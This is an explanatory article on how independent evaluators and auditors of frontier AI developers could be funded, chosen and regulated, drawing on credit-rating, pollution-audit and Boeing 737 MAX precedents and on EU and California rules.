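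Insurers have good reason to want accurate assessments, since they pay if something goes wrong. But bond insurers had their own money at stake before 2008 and still guaranteed many mortgage securities that failed. Some insurers have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies. An insurer also has little reason to study a catastrophe so large that it could never pay the claims.

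A levy could raise enough money without being a heavy burden. A 0.1% levy on OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue would raise $100 million a year at their combined July rate of $100 billion a year. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with more than 100 technical staff, has an annual budget of £66 million.

A levy solves only part of the problem if developers still choose who assesses them. They could pick the evaluator known to be most lenient, which is close to rating shopping even if they don't pay the evaluator directly. A common fund would work better if its managers also assigned the evaluators.

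The best evidence for that combination comes from pollution control. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013) ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own environmental auditors. The auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment can't show which change mattered most, and a second inspector can recheck a smokestack reading more easily than a judgement about catastrophic risk.

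### Should public bodies do the work?

In *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations and Audits?*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared auditing in nine other regimes. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that require looking inside the model. Private auditors under public supervision could handle company governance, security and tests that need only a model's answers. A large jurisdiction such as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of public employees for this.

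Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors with public oversight, partly because governments struggle to match private salaries. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, killing 346 people. The US aviation regulator had delegated so much work that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported "undue pressure" from managers. Public authority did little good in this case because the regulator relied on the manufacturer's own staff.

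### What the law requires

The EU comes closest to requiring outside assessment, through its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. A developer that signs the code must have independent outsiders evaluate its models unless it can't find qualified ones. That exception could be important, since only a few hundred people worldwide do this work full-time. Signing makes it easier for a developer to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, but Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues. The AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, so that the developer doesn't choose the evaluator.

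California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to explain how they use outside evaluators and to report how far those evaluators were involved, but it does not require them to use any. At the national level, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence made what Anthropic describes as a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but a company can interpret a pledge in its own favor.

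### If a grade starts to matter

Capital rules rewarded high credit ratings, but no rule yet rewards an AI developer for a favourable assessment. Evaluators therefore face less pressure to give one, but developers can also ignore unfavourable assessments. Apollo Research warns that evaluations "may not amount to much" if they carry little weight in developers' decisions.

Brundage and colleagues want government buyers to require audits, and propose four "assurance levels" that describe how much confidence an audit can provide. A buyer in a hurry might mistake these levels for safety grades. If a contract worth billions depended on a favourable audit, developers would have a strong reason to look for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues would counter this with standard contracts, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a public body that could withdraw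 an auditor's accreditation.

The EU's disclosure rule against rating shopping suggests another safeguard. A similar rule could require AI developers to name every evaluator they approached, including those they rejected or whose access they ended.
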